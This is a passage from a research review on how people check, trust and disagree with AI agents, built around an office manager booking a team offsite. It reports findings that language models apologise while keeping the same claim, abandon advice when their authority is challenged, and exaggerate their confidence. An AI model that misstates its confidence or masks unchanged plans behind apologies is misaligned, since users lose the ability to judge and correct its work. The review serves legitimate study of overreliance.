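People who had answered questions read each answer for 55.0 seconds on average, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who had not. They also spent less time deciding what to do with it (60.4 seconds, compared with 81.0). The averages imply a 32 per cent reduction in reading time, but a few very slow readers probably inflate that figure. The reduction is 23 per cent in a statistical model that gives less weight to extreme times. Reading time was also shorter when only correct answers were compared (53.3 seconds, compared with 75.5), so the difference did not arise only because people in the other group stopped to deal with mistakes they had found.

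People who had answered the agent's questions accepted more of its answers unchanged, both correct and faulty. They accepted 76 per cent of correct answers, compared with 61 per cent in the other group, and 52 per cent of faulty answers, compared with 39 per cent. How often people accepted a faulty answer depended heavily on where the mistake was, as the table of faulty answers shows.

| Percentage of faulty answers | No questions | Mistake in a topic asked about | Mistake in the other topic |
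|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39 | 60 | 43 |
| Did not ask to change the faulty paragraph | 57 | 72 | 59 |
| Named the mistake in a written request | 38 | 23 | 37 |
| Later said they had noticed it | 50 | 37 | 43 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty answers than people who had answered none, but nearly all of the difference came from mistakes in the topics they had discussed with it. When the mistake was in another topic, they accepted faulty answers and named mistakes about as often as the other group. They may have skimmed the paragraphs on the topics they had discussed and read the remaining one as carefully as anyone else. Zheng and colleagues can't confirm this because they timed only whole answers.

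The last row of the table comes from the end of the study, when the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants may have overstated what they noticed once they knew the answer, but their reports fit how they had acted. Those who said they had noticed the specific mistake had left the faulty paragraph alone, without asking for a change, only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for those who said they had merely suspected a problem and 92 per cent for those who said they had noticed nothing.

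### More acceptance without much better judgement

When the agent asked questions, people accepted more of its answers, both correct and faulty, but were hardly any better at telling them apart. They accepted 76% of correct answers and 52% of faulty ones, compared with 61% and 39% without questions. If the questions had made people better judges, the gap between the two rates should have widened. It was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

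People sometimes rejected an answer as a matter of taste rather than to correct an error. In the group without questions, the assistant chose between the preference options at random, so an answer could meet every constraint and still recommend a lively hotel to someone who wanted a quiet one. People in that group asked for changes as a matter of taste on 19 per cent of all answers, compared with 11 per cent among those who had answered questions. Some of the extra acceptance therefore came from answers that better matched people's preferences, which is what clarifying questions are supposed to achieve.

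Taste also affects the figures for faulty answers. Someone might reject the New York plan because they want a quicker lunch, without adding up the hotel's fees. A stricter test counts only the written requests that named the planted mistake. People named it in 38 per cent of faulty answers when the agent asked no questions and in 30 per cent when it did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, people named the mistake in about 62 per cent of the faulty answers they sent back.

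There is good evidence that the questions led people to accept more answers, including faulty ones, but weaker evidence that they led people to overlook more mistakes overall. The difference between topics is better supported, because it also holds on the stricter test. People who had answered questions named 23 per cent of the mistakes in the topics they were asked about and 37 per cent in the remaining topic, a significant difference.

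The harm from this extra acceptance depends on how often the agent is wrong. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, which would be intolerable in a real product. Suppose instead that an agent is right nine times in ten and people accept its answers at the rates Zheng and colleagues found. For every 100 answers, people would accept 13.5 more correct ones and 1.3 more faulty ones if the agent asked questions.

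Getting about ten extra good answers for each extra bad one is a good tradeoff for dinner reservations, but a poor one for the offsite if a non-refundable booking that breaks company policy does more harm than ten unnecessary revisions. The estimate may also be optimistic, since people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. The expected-utility rule for deciding whether to ask weighs a better result against the burden of an interruption, but doesn't account for this loss of checking.

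The experiment also differed from ordinary use in ways that could have affected the result in either direction. Nobody had to live in the flat or pay for the hotel, and people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. On the other hand, participants saw a short answer next to a list of requirements, while the manager would have a long itinerary and a travel policy she may never have opened.

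### Trust in the answer and trust in the assistant

Answering the assistant's questions improved people's impression of the exchange. On seven-point scales, those who answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4 and their satisfaction at 5.3, compared with 4.9 on both in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check the plans (5.1, compared with 5.7). But the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three items measuring trust in the assistant.

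When asked directly, though, 81 per cent of those who had answered questions agreed that the questions had made them trust the final answer more. This item requires people to imagine how they would have felt about the same answer without the questions, and its wording suggests the effect it is meant to measure. The comparison between groups avoids both problems, but it had only about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

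Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they would be in using each answer unchanged. Average confidence was 61.1 without questions and 68.1 with them, a significant difference. These ratings are better evidence of trust in the answers because they don't depend on people explaining their own reactions, so the questions probably did raise that trust. It is still unknown whether they raise trust in the assistant, and three short exchanges may be too few to change someone's general opinion of it.

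People's confidence ratings, like their acceptance rates, discriminated poorly between correct and faulty answers. Without questions, people rated correct answers 69.8 and faulty ones 56.8, a gap of 13 points. With questions, the ratings rose to 78.1 and 63.1, a gap of 15. Trust increased, but what Lee and See call its resolution hardly improved.

### Grounding or personalisation

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations for why people checked less. The first is grounding. When an assistant asks a question and then writes a paragraph that reflects the reply, people have good evidence that it understood them, and they may treat that part of the task as settled. Once the manager has the riverside hotel she asked for, she may feel that the hotel is dealt with, even though she hasn't looked at the room rate.

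The other explanation is personalisation. People may read a recommendation less critically when it matches their tastes, because it can seem like careful advice. An agent that remembered the manager's taste for riverside hotels from earlier trips could have this effect without asking her anything.

Both explanations predict that people will overlook more mistakes in the topics asked about, and the experiment can't separate them. The assistant tailored its paragraph to the person's reply on every topic it asked about, and chose an option at random on the rest. To separate the explanations, researchers would need some people whose replies the assistant ignored and others who got tailored paragraphs without being asked any questions. Zheng and colleagues chose to study the usual case, in which an assistant asks questions and tailors its text to the replies.

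They think both effects were at work. Their evidence for grounding is that people felt less need to double-check the plans as a whole, which personalised paragraphs alone might not explain. That is suggestive, but someone pleased with two paragraphs out of three could easily feel more relaxed about the whole plan.

If grounding is responsible, designers might reduce the problem by having the agent make clear that it has understood a preference but has not yet checked the price. If personalisation is responsible, agents that remember their users will cause the same problem even if they ask fewer questions.

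People who had answered questions had already read about the main options and their drawbacks, which may also have helped them read the answer faster. This familiarity could explain much of the fall in reading time, which didn't include the time spent on the questions. It doesn't explain as well why they accepted more mistakes in the topics they knew best.

### When questions help and when they annoy

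Other studies have also found that people like being asked good questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version of it trained to ask for more context, in random order. They rated the version trained to ask for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, participants had valued being asked questions even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

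Questions should be especially useful in health, because most people don't know which symptoms matter. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full description, but performance fell by more than half when members of the public had to describe the same scenarios. High ratings don't show that people checked the advice they got. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied but checked less.

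Clarifying questions can raise trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort, according to *Ask Before or After?* (Jung and colleagues, 2026), which Zheng and colleagues cite. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, only 17 per cent of people agreed that answering took extra effort, but the task was easy, with two questions and two options for each. An agent that asks the manager to type out her requirements for an offsite would probably get a less favourable rating.

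In studies of web search, poor clarifying questions harmed users. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, gave 89 people search tasks such as finding information about the city of Bellevue in Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with a list of places. A poor one was about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Poor questions lowered search performance and satisfaction, although a good question later partly made up for this. People did best when the system showed only good questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) found that middling questions were harmful too, and concluded that asking nothing may be better than asking a mediocre question.

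Zou and colleagues found that people explored the search results more after a good question and less after a poor one. Zheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their experiment, where participants rated the questions as useful (7.7 and 8.0 out of 10) and then spent less time on the answers.

However, Zou and colleagues compared good questions with poor ones, while Zheng and colleagues compared good questions with none. The tasks also differed. Search results leave the user to open the links and judge them, so a good question gives her more worth reading. Zheng and colleagues' participants got a finished recommendation that they could simply accept. An agent that returns a complete itinerary is much closer to Zheng and colleagues' task.

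People can also give wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered an average of 11 to 21 questions, and most found the system helpful. But 12 to 17 per cent of their answers contradicted the product's description. Wrong answers make a correct result less likely, but the person may still feel understood.

### Taking part in the agent's plan

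Questions about preferences never make the user look at how the agent means to do the job, so letting her work on the plan itself might prevent the fall in checking. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that drew up a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The six tasks included exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's initial plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

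Being involved did not make people better at judging the plans. Those who could not edit the plan said they trusted about 87 per cent of the sound plans and about the same share of the flawed ones. He and colleagues scored trust as calibrated when a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, so anyone who trusted all six plans would score 0.5. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, whether or not people could edit. Ratings of general trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

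This score is a little harsh. The agent completed the flawed credit-card plan correctly 78 per cent of the time without any help, so it was not foolish to trust it. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent always missed one of them unless someone changed the plan. Even so, 80 to 89 per cent of people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. Most of those who could edit it also trusted their version, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them ended up with both transactions done.

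People's involvement sometimes improved the result. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people approved each action, the success rate rose from about 5 per cent to 23 per cent. But when people edited sound plans, they tended to make them worse. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded in 95 per cent of cases alone and in 75 per cent when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Involvement also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

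The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the editing rules were awkward because each main step had to contain exactly one action. With a better agent, fewer plans would need fixing, so careless editing might do more harm than good. Even then, a plausible plan would probably still be hard to judge, including for someone who had just been working on it. He and colleagues conclude that how much users are involved should depend on the task and the user. For the offsite, this suggests that the agent should stop for the manager's approval at the payment page but not involve her in choosing the order in which it searches for hotels.

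### Getting people to check again

Zheng and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the benefits of clarifying questions without making users check less, but they did not test any of them. One is for the answer to distinguish the parts that follow the user's preferences from the constraints the system has checked and the assumptions it has made. For the manager, the itinerary might read "Riverside, as you asked. Room rate: 20 euros over the company cap." They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make the problem worse by reinforcing the impression that nothing there needs attention.

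Giving people more information doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the claims in a language model's answers to research questions alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less than when they used a standard interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real change in reliance. The result is still a reason to measure what users do with such information as well as what they think of it.

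Another suggestion is for the system to run extra checks on the topics it has asked about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there. These checks don't depend on the user's attention, but they work only if the system has information about the constraint and can detect when its answer breaks it. For example, an agent can easily compare a room rate with the cap in a travel policy, but only if it has read the policy.

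Zheng and colleagues also suggest asking the user a question after the answer, to make her compare the plan with her requirements. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must stop and think before accepting its advice. The question might help the people who suspected a mistake but let it through, by giving them a reason to look again. It would also take more time, so the researchers recommend saving it for the parts of an answer where a mistake would matter.

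The type of prompt seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts for people using AI to help them write. It measured overreliance as the failure to spot errors in the AI's plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest with a prompt called "Assumptions" and highest with one called "WhatIf". This difference was small and was the only significant one between the groups, so it doesn't establish that "Assumptions" is better than no prompt. It does suggest that making people think is not enough if they think about the wrong thing. If the agent asks the manager "Are you happy with this itinerary?", she can say yes without looking at the room rate, but she would have to look at it to answer "Is 170 euros a night within your company's limit?"

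## Working out what a disagreement is about

Suppose the agent proposes a hotel for the offsite and the manager replies, "No, not that hotel." The agent now knows not to pay for the rooms, but not why she objects. If she thinks the hotel has no meeting room, the agent should check whether it has one. If she wanted to choose the hotel herself, checking won't help.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that an agent's response should depend on the kind of disagreement. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. They object to systems that handle every disagreement with a fixed number of rounds of debate, because such systems have no principled way to tell when the conversation has achieved its purpose. Theirs is a position paper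 and doesn't measure how much matching the response to the disagreement helps.

The same terms appear in a classification of dialogues that the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, explain its six types by how each starts and what it is for. In information-seeking, one person lacks knowledge that the other has. In an inquiry, nobody knows the answer and the parties look for proof. Persuasion starts from opposing views, deliberation from a need to act, and negotiation from conflicting interests between parties who need to cooperate. The sixth type, eristic dialogue, is a quarrel.

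### Six meanings of one sentence

The manager's four words could express any of six conflicts. The table extends Mirsky and colleagues' pairings to misunderstandings, values and authority.

| Kind of conflict | What the manager might mean | Fitting response | Type of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover misunderstanding | "Not the one at the airport." (The agent meant the riverside hotel of the same name.) | Ask | Information-seeking |
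| Fact | "It has no meeting room." (The agent found a listing that shows one.) | Inquire | Inquiry |
| Plan | "Two rented flats would suit us better." | Deliberate | Deliberation |
| Interests | "Finance saves money and my team spends an hour a day on the bus." | Negotiate | Negotiation |
| Values | "They underpay their cleaners, and I'd rather pay more elsewhere." | Set out the choice and refer it to whoever has authority to make it | No exact match |
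| Who decides | "I want to choose the hotel myself." | Refer the choice to whoever has authority | No exact match |

In Walton and Krabbe's scheme, the dispute about the meeting room is closer to persuasion, because the manager and the agent already hold opposite views. But the agent has no reason to try to win. It can ask the hotel, and the two of them have to combine their judgements only if no such check is possible.

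The agent has nothing to gain for itself in the dispute over the bus ride. The manager's interests conflict with the finance team's, and the agent acts for the company as well as for her. It might help her make a case to finance or look for terms that suit both sides, but it can't settle the dispute by conceding something on finance's behalf.

More information may not resolve the dispute about the cleaners' pay, because the manager and the company could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much fair pay matters compared with a low price. Mirsky and colleagues point out that such a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean anyone has made a mistake, and that merging several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. If the agent labels the cheap hotel "best overall", the manager can't see that price counted for more than pay. *Can Generative AI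 help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype instructed to separate disputes about cause and effect from disputes about which moral commitments should come first.

The instructions or the company's rules may already specify who decides. The manager can choose among hotels, but only finance can approve a non-refundable rate. Walton and Macagno note that a deliberation can end when an authority decides, even if not everyone agrees. Mirsky and colleagues add that a user may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep control of consequential decisions. The manager's request to "book" the offsite doesn't make clear whether she expected to approve the hotel first.

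### How to find out which one it is

The agent should rule out a misunderstanding first, because misunderstandings are common and usually easy to check for. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for anything that slowed the user's progress. It found friction in 49.7 per cent of them. In 42.0 per cent of the conversations with friction, the user had left something out and the assistant had then misread the request. In another 18.8 per cent, the main source of friction was the user's omission alone.

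Friction is much broader than conflict, since it includes invented facts and tasks the model couldn't do. The sample also excluded Anthropic's agent products, so the figures don't measure how often people and agents misunderstand each other. They do suggest that an agent should consider whether it has misread the request before defending its choice.

The agent also has to remember that its view of the conflict is a guess. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005), in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, worked out how a software agent could choose among Walton and Krabbe's dialogues. The agent can compare what the two parties believe. If only one knows the answer, for example, they need information-seeking. But the agent that starts the dialogue can't see into the other party's mind, so it has to rely on what it thinks the other believes and wants. If it wrongly assumes that the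 manager doesn't know about the meeting room, it will tell her something she already knows.

For this reason, Cogan and colleagues add a "verification" dialogue, in which an agent that already has a view checks whether the other party shares it. For example, the agent might ask, "You mean the riverside hotel, not the one at the airport?" They point out that this establishes what the other party believes but not why. If the manager says yes, the agent can rule out the mix-up over names but not the other five possibilities, so it should then ask what is wrong with the hotel. Their protocols are for programs exchanging logical statements, and a person might give a polite reason instead of the true one.

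Once the manager has answered, the agent can test the possibilities by imagining that one difference at a time has gone away:

1. If she would stop objecting once they both meant the same hotel and the same request, it was a misunderstanding.
2. If she would stop objecting once they agreed on the facts, it is a dispute of fact.
3. If they agree on the facts and on what the trip is for, but favour different ways of arranging it, it is a dispute over the plan.
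4. If one party would bear a cost so that another could benefit, it is a clash of interests.
5. If they would still rank the options differently with nothing to gain or lose themselves, it is a clash of values.
6. If she would object even to the hotel that she would have picked herself, it is a dispute over who decides.

Even when another explanation fits, it is worth checking whether the disagreement is also about authority. The manager may be right that the hotel has no meeting room and also resent not having been asked. If the agent corrects the mistake by booking a different hotel without consulting her, she will have the same complaint again.

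### How disagreements in teams turn personal

Researchers who study human teams classify conflict differently. Matthews and colleagues review four kinds. They define task conflict as disagreement about how best to do the work, and relationship conflict as personal animosity. Process conflict is about how the team is organised, such as who is responsible for what. Status conflict is about people's positions in the team's hierarchy, as when someone gets a job they consider beneath them.

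The disputes about the meeting room and the flats are task conflicts. "I want to choose the hotel myself" could be a process conflict about who does what, or a status conflict if the manager feels that software has overruled her. Relationship conflict has no row in the table because it isn't about the hotel, although an argument about a hotel can start it.

Task conflict turns personal when someone takes disagreement about the work as criticism of themselves. Relationship and process conflict usually damage a team's performance, while task conflict can improve it if the team handles it well. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the same escalation could happen when people have to accept a machine's judgement. According to the 2025 review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, early confusion over roles can also contribute to personal conflict if it goes unmanaged, and AI agents will probably make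 this more complicated because their roles can change during a task.

Limited evidence suggests that disagreement from an AI affects how people feel in a team. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared teams with supportive AI personas to teams with contrarian ones. On a creative task, median scores for psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished for it, were about 40 with supportive personas and 33 to 35 with contrarian ones. The contrarian personas didn't clearly improve the discussion. Median discussion quality was 3.00 to 3.33 in teams with contrarian personas and 3.67 in all-human teams. These figures are descriptive. The AI members also took part undetected, so people may react differently to a contrary opinion they know comes from software.

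### Seeing the agent as a tool or a teammate

Matthews and colleagues propose that whether a disagreement with an AI becomes personal depends on the person's mental model of the AI, meaning their idea of what it is and how it behaves. They contrast two mental models, one of the AI as an advanced tool and the other as a humanlike teammate.

Someone who sees the agent as a tool treats a disagreement as a technical fault. If the agent keeps proposing the hotel with the long bus ride, the manager may conclude that it ranks hotels by price and ignores travel time. This can damage only her performance-based trust. The remedy is to show her the data and the method, so she can see what went wrong and change how much travel time counts.

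Someone who sees the agent as a teammate is more likely to explain the disagreement with a story about motives. Matthews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a phishing email and a parole hearing. A person can judge the email by adding up warning signs, such as a false sender address, but a parole board also imagines the prisoner's life after release. In the same way, the manager may decide the agent is taking finance's side or doesn't care about her team. She then needs relation-based trust as well as performance-based trust. The proposed remedy is a conversation in which the agent shows that it understands her goal and gives her reason to believe it is acting in good faith.

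The agent has to deserve that trust. It also acts for the company, so telling her that it is entirely on her side would be false. It would be more honest to say that it understands why the bus ride matters to her and that it also has to follow the company's travel policy.

Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary, and the support for its parts is uneven. Research supports the theory's starting distinctions between task and relationship conflict, between the two kinds of trust, and between tools and teammates. There is also good evidence that humanlike design encourages people to think of a system as human. In one of the group's earlier studies, people rated their trust in robots across 20 security scenarios. Trust in robots that took physical measurements, such as detecting chemical traces, formed a separate factor from trust in robots that judged people's behaviour, although the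 two were correlated. This fits the theory, but another explanation may be that people thought reading aggression from someone's posture was harder than taking a physical measurement.

In the most relevant experiment, participants judged whether urban scenes contained a threat, working with a simulated robot that disagreed with them about most of the scenes. Some could hold a scripted dialogue in which the robot justified its judgement, and in one condition they also heard its "inner speech", an account of the reasoning behind it. In the control conditions, the robot gave a single explanatory message or a statement that it meant well. The dialogue and inner speech both reduced trust and willingness to compromise, though the researchers had expected them to increase both.

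Their explanation is that a robot that talks through its reasoning seems more like a teammate, so its constant disagreement made it seem obstructive. They proposed this after seeing the results. Another possibility is that more dialogue simply gave people more reasoning to find fault with. In studies of physical robots in cooperative settings, inner speech has had good effects, which suggests that the amount of conflict matters, but those studies differed in other ways too.

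The central claim, that a person's mental model determines how they reason about a disagreement and what kind of conflict follows, is still conjecture. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that causation might run the other way, with an agent's conversational style leading people to see it as human. They also say the theory can't yet support specific design recommendations, so the two remedies are hypotheses. No standard scale separates the two kinds of trust, and much of the research comes from military and security settings.

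The theory can't replace the six questions either. A manager who sees the agent only as a tool can still object that it chose a hotel without her approval, just as she might object to an automatic payment she hadn't authorised. Her complaint is about control, so better data or a more sympathetic tone wouldn't resolve it.

### What goes wrong when the agent misreads the objection

If the manager says "I want to choose the hotel myself" and the agent replies with the hotel's ratings and its distance from the station, it has treated a disagreement about who should decide as one about facts. Each reason it adds defends a choice she didn't want it to make. She may conclude that it isn't listening, or give in because the explanation sounds convincing. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without revealing what the recommendation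 was based on.

Current models don't reliably separate objections to their authority from objections to what they said. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models reacted when a simulated user challenged their answers in different ways. When the models had given advice, a challenge to the evidence made them keep their original claim 9.4 percentage points more often than average. A challenge to their right to advise, such as "You're not qualified to advise on this", made them keep it 6.7 points less often, even though that objection gives no reason to think the advice was wrong. The effect of challenging their right to advise ranged from a drop of 26.4 points for one model to a slight rise for others.

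The models also passed authority to someone else in 28 per cent of their replies about advice, often by recommending a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. That can be sensible for a health question, but an expert isn't necessarily the person entitled to decide. If the office manager wants to pick the hotel herself, neither a referral to a travel consultant nor more ratings would address her objection.

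An apology can hide the mistake. Across all the challenges, the models apologised in 33 per cent of replies and kept their original claim in 59 per cent of those. Keeping the claim is reasonable if it was right, as nearly all of the models' initial answers to factual questions were. But if the agent says "You're right, I'm sorry" and then proposes the same hotel, the manager may think it has changed its plan. Alnasser and colleagues used scripted challenges and didn't measure how people reacted to the replies, so the effect on trust is unknown.

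Treating a question of fact or safety as a negotiation is also a mistake. Walton and Macagno give the example of a builder who wants to lay foundations two feet deep when the owner thinks five feet is more usual. The builder says that he gave way on the roof girders, so the owner should now give way on the foundations. The sensible reply is to ask what the safety standards require, since a concession about the roof doesn't make shallow foundations any safer. Similarly, the manager can't make a room comply with the company's rate cap by giving way on the dates.

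An agent can also mistake a factual disagreement for a dispute over authority. If the manager wrongly says that the hotel has no meeting room, and the agent replies that the choice is hers and drops the matter, the team may lose the only hotel within its budget when one phone call would have settled the question.

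## Settling disagreements about facts and judgments

A phone call can settle whether a hotel has a meeting room, but not whether fares to Lisbon will rise next week or which of eight hotels would suit the team best. On questions like these, the manager and the agent can want the same result and still disagree, because the evidence is incomplete and they weigh it differently. They need to work out why their judgements differ and how to combine them, rather than bargain as they might over conflicting interests. Most of the research on this has studied pairs of people.

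### Disagreeing without different principles

Psychologists often analyse such disagreements with Egon Brunswik's Lens Model, which describes how people use cues they can observe to judge something they can't observe directly. The manager can't observe how well a hotel will suit her team, so she judges it from the price, the reviews and the travel time. Her judgement policy is the weight she gives to each cue. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes how, in 1965, Kenneth Hammond applied the model to conflict. He argued that people can disagree for purely cognitive reasons, without any clash of motives or values.

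Suppose the manager and the agent each score the same set of hotels. The Lens Model equation shows what their agreement depends on:

r = G × R1 × R2 + C × √(1 − R1²) × √(1 − R2²)

- r is the correlation between their scores.
- G is the similarity of their policies, measured as the correlation between the scores they would give if each applied their policy perfectly.
- R1 and R2 are their consistency, or how closely each one's actual scores follow their own policy.
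- C is the correlation between the parts of their scores that the policies don't explain.

If the two have identical policies, G is 1. If each also applies the policy with a consistency of 0.8 and their errors are unrelated, C is 0 and their scores correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With normally distributed scores, they would then rank two randomly chosen hotels in opposite orders about 28 per cent of the time, even though they agree completely about what makes a good hotel.

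Two perfectly consistent judges whose policies correlate at 0.64 would disagree just as much, so you can't tell the cause of a disagreement from its size. Dhami and Olsson use the term "false disagreement" for cases where people agree in principle but apply their policies inconsistently. Correlated cues can also hide a real difference between policies. If well-reviewed hotels tend to be central, a manager who cares about location and an agent that ranks by reviews will usually choose the same hotel, but not when the best-reviewed one is in the suburbs.

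The agent can check its own consistency by scoring the hotels again in a different order. If its scores change much, it should average several rounds before discussing principles. A low measure of consistency can also be misleading, because researchers usually estimate a policy by fitting a simple weighted sum. A manager who rejects every hotel without a lift may look inconsistent in such a model even though she is following a strict rule.

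Agreeing on a policy doesn't end the disagreement immediately. In experiments, Berndt Brehmer and others trained pairs of people to rely on different cues and then had them make joint judgements. Their policies became more alike, but they gave up their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones, so they became less consistent and disagreed almost as much as before. The manager might accept the agent's point about travel time and still score the next few hotels inconsistently. The agent shouldn't conclude that she has rejected the point.

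One remedy is cognitive feedback, which shows people how much weight their own judgements give to each piece of information. According to Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), people learn complex judgement tasks much better from it than from being told the outcomes, and it has helped to resolve disagreements. Matthews and colleagues recommend it for disagreements between people and AI. In their research on judging threats, people combined what they could see with cues from a human or AI partner fairly rationally, but they gave too little weight to some of the partner's cues, including sensor readings that suggested aggression.

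If the agent is a language model, developers should use its behaviour to work out how much weight it gives each factor, because Mirsky and colleagues warn that its explanation may not reveal what its answer was based on. If the agent says that travel time matters most, a developer can test this by changing the travel time in a hotel's listing and seeing how much the score changes.

### When two judgements are better than one

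In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how well two people combine their judgements on a simple visual task. On each trial, both people briefly saw two displays, one after the other, each containing six striped patches in a circle. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. If they chose differently, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In most of the experiments, they then learned the correct answer.

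The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how sharply their choices changed as the difference in contrast grew. They then compared the pair's sensitivity with predictions from four models of what partners might communicate. The last two columns of the table show each model's prediction for equal partners and for a pair in which one member is much weaker.

| What the partners use | Joint sensitivity | Sensitivities of 1 and 1 | Sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 |
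|---|---|---|---|
| Their choices, with a coin flip if they disagree | (s1 + s2)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their choices and past results, so they follow the better partner | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their choices and their confidence on each trial | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and how reliable it was | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

The confidence-sharing formula assumes that each partner reports how strongly the evidence points to one display, relative to the usual noise in their own perception. The pair then adds the two reports and chooses the display the total favours. The signals add up to s1 + s2. Each report contains one unit of noise, but independent errors partly cancel, so the total contains only √2 units.

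Equal partners who share their confidence therefore do about 41 per cent better than either would alone. The pair does worse than its better member when s2 is below about 0.41 times s1, since (s1 + s2)/√2 is then less than s1. This happens because the pair gives both reports equal weight, even though the weaker partner's report contains as much noise as the better partner's and less signal.

The results fitted this model. In 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities, joint decisions were significantly better than the better member's own. Bahrami and colleagues then tested 11 more pairs, secretly adding noise to one or both partners' displays. The benefit disappeared when only one partner had a noisy display, and most pairs below the predicted threshold did worse than their better member.

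They also tested whether the partners needed to talk. In 14 pairs who could see each other's choices but not discuss them, joint decisions were no better than the better member's, even though both learned the correct answer each time. In another 11 pairs, who could talk but never learned the answers, joint decisions were still better than the better member's. People evidently learned something useful from how sure their partner was on a particular trial, and they couldn't get it from the partner's record alone.

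These were small experiments on a visual task, so nobody should use 0.41 as a cut-off for ignoring an AI agent. The model's more general lesson is that the manager needs to know both how sure the agent is in this case and how good it usually is. If she weighted each report by the sensitivity of whoever made it, she would reach the level in the last row of the table, where even a weak partner helps a little.

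### What an agent's confidence is worth

The benefit of combining judgments depends on how closely each party's confidence follows the evidence. Suppose the manager's sensitivity in predicting fares is 1 and the agent's is 0.5. If both report their confidence accurately, the formula gives a joint sensitivity of 1.06. If the agent exaggerates its confidence by a factor of k, the formula becomes (s1 + k × s2)/√(1 + k²). Doubling the agent's confidence lowers the joint sensitivity to 0.89, and tripling it gives 0.79. In both cases, the manager would do better by ignoring the agent, even though the agent has useful information.

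An agent can also sound equally sure about everything. The manager then learns nothing about the case at hand from its tone and has only the agent's choice and past record to go on, like the pairs who weren't allowed to talk. A fluent explanation can be equally uninformative if an explanation for the opposite forecast would have sounded just as convincing.

People don't reliably correct for misleading confidence. Relying on how confidently someone speaks, known as the confidence heuristic, often works. Asher Koriat showed that choosing the more confident of two answers can produce the benefit of working in a pair without any discussion. But in his work, which Bownds (2012) summarises, confidence reflected how widely people shared an answer more than whether it was correct, so following the more confident person makes results worse on questions that most people get wrong. According to *How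 trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, pairs keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them.

"Fairly sure" is also hard to interpret. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence meant different things to different people. Human partners can adjust to each other over time, but a new user has no history with the agent. If someone has kept a record of the agent's forecasts, it would help her more to read "When I forecast a rise a week ahead, I have been right 6 times out of 10".

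How an agent supports its answer also affects how much people rely on it. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, and more when it gave explanations. Sources helped people reject wrong answers. An agent that only explains its answer may therefore persuade the manager more often than it should, while a link to the fare history lets the manager check the answer.

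Even accurate confidence helps less when both parties make the same mistakes. The 41 per cent gain applies only if their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the manager and the agent both read the same travel site, the gain for equal partners falls to about 15 per cent. For the same reason, quick agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) similarly concluded that when two AI agents categorised passages of text together, debate could be a sign of accurate work, and quick agreement didn't guarantee a sound decision. Unlike human coders, the agents didn't ask each other probing questions.

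### Taking advice from people and algorithms

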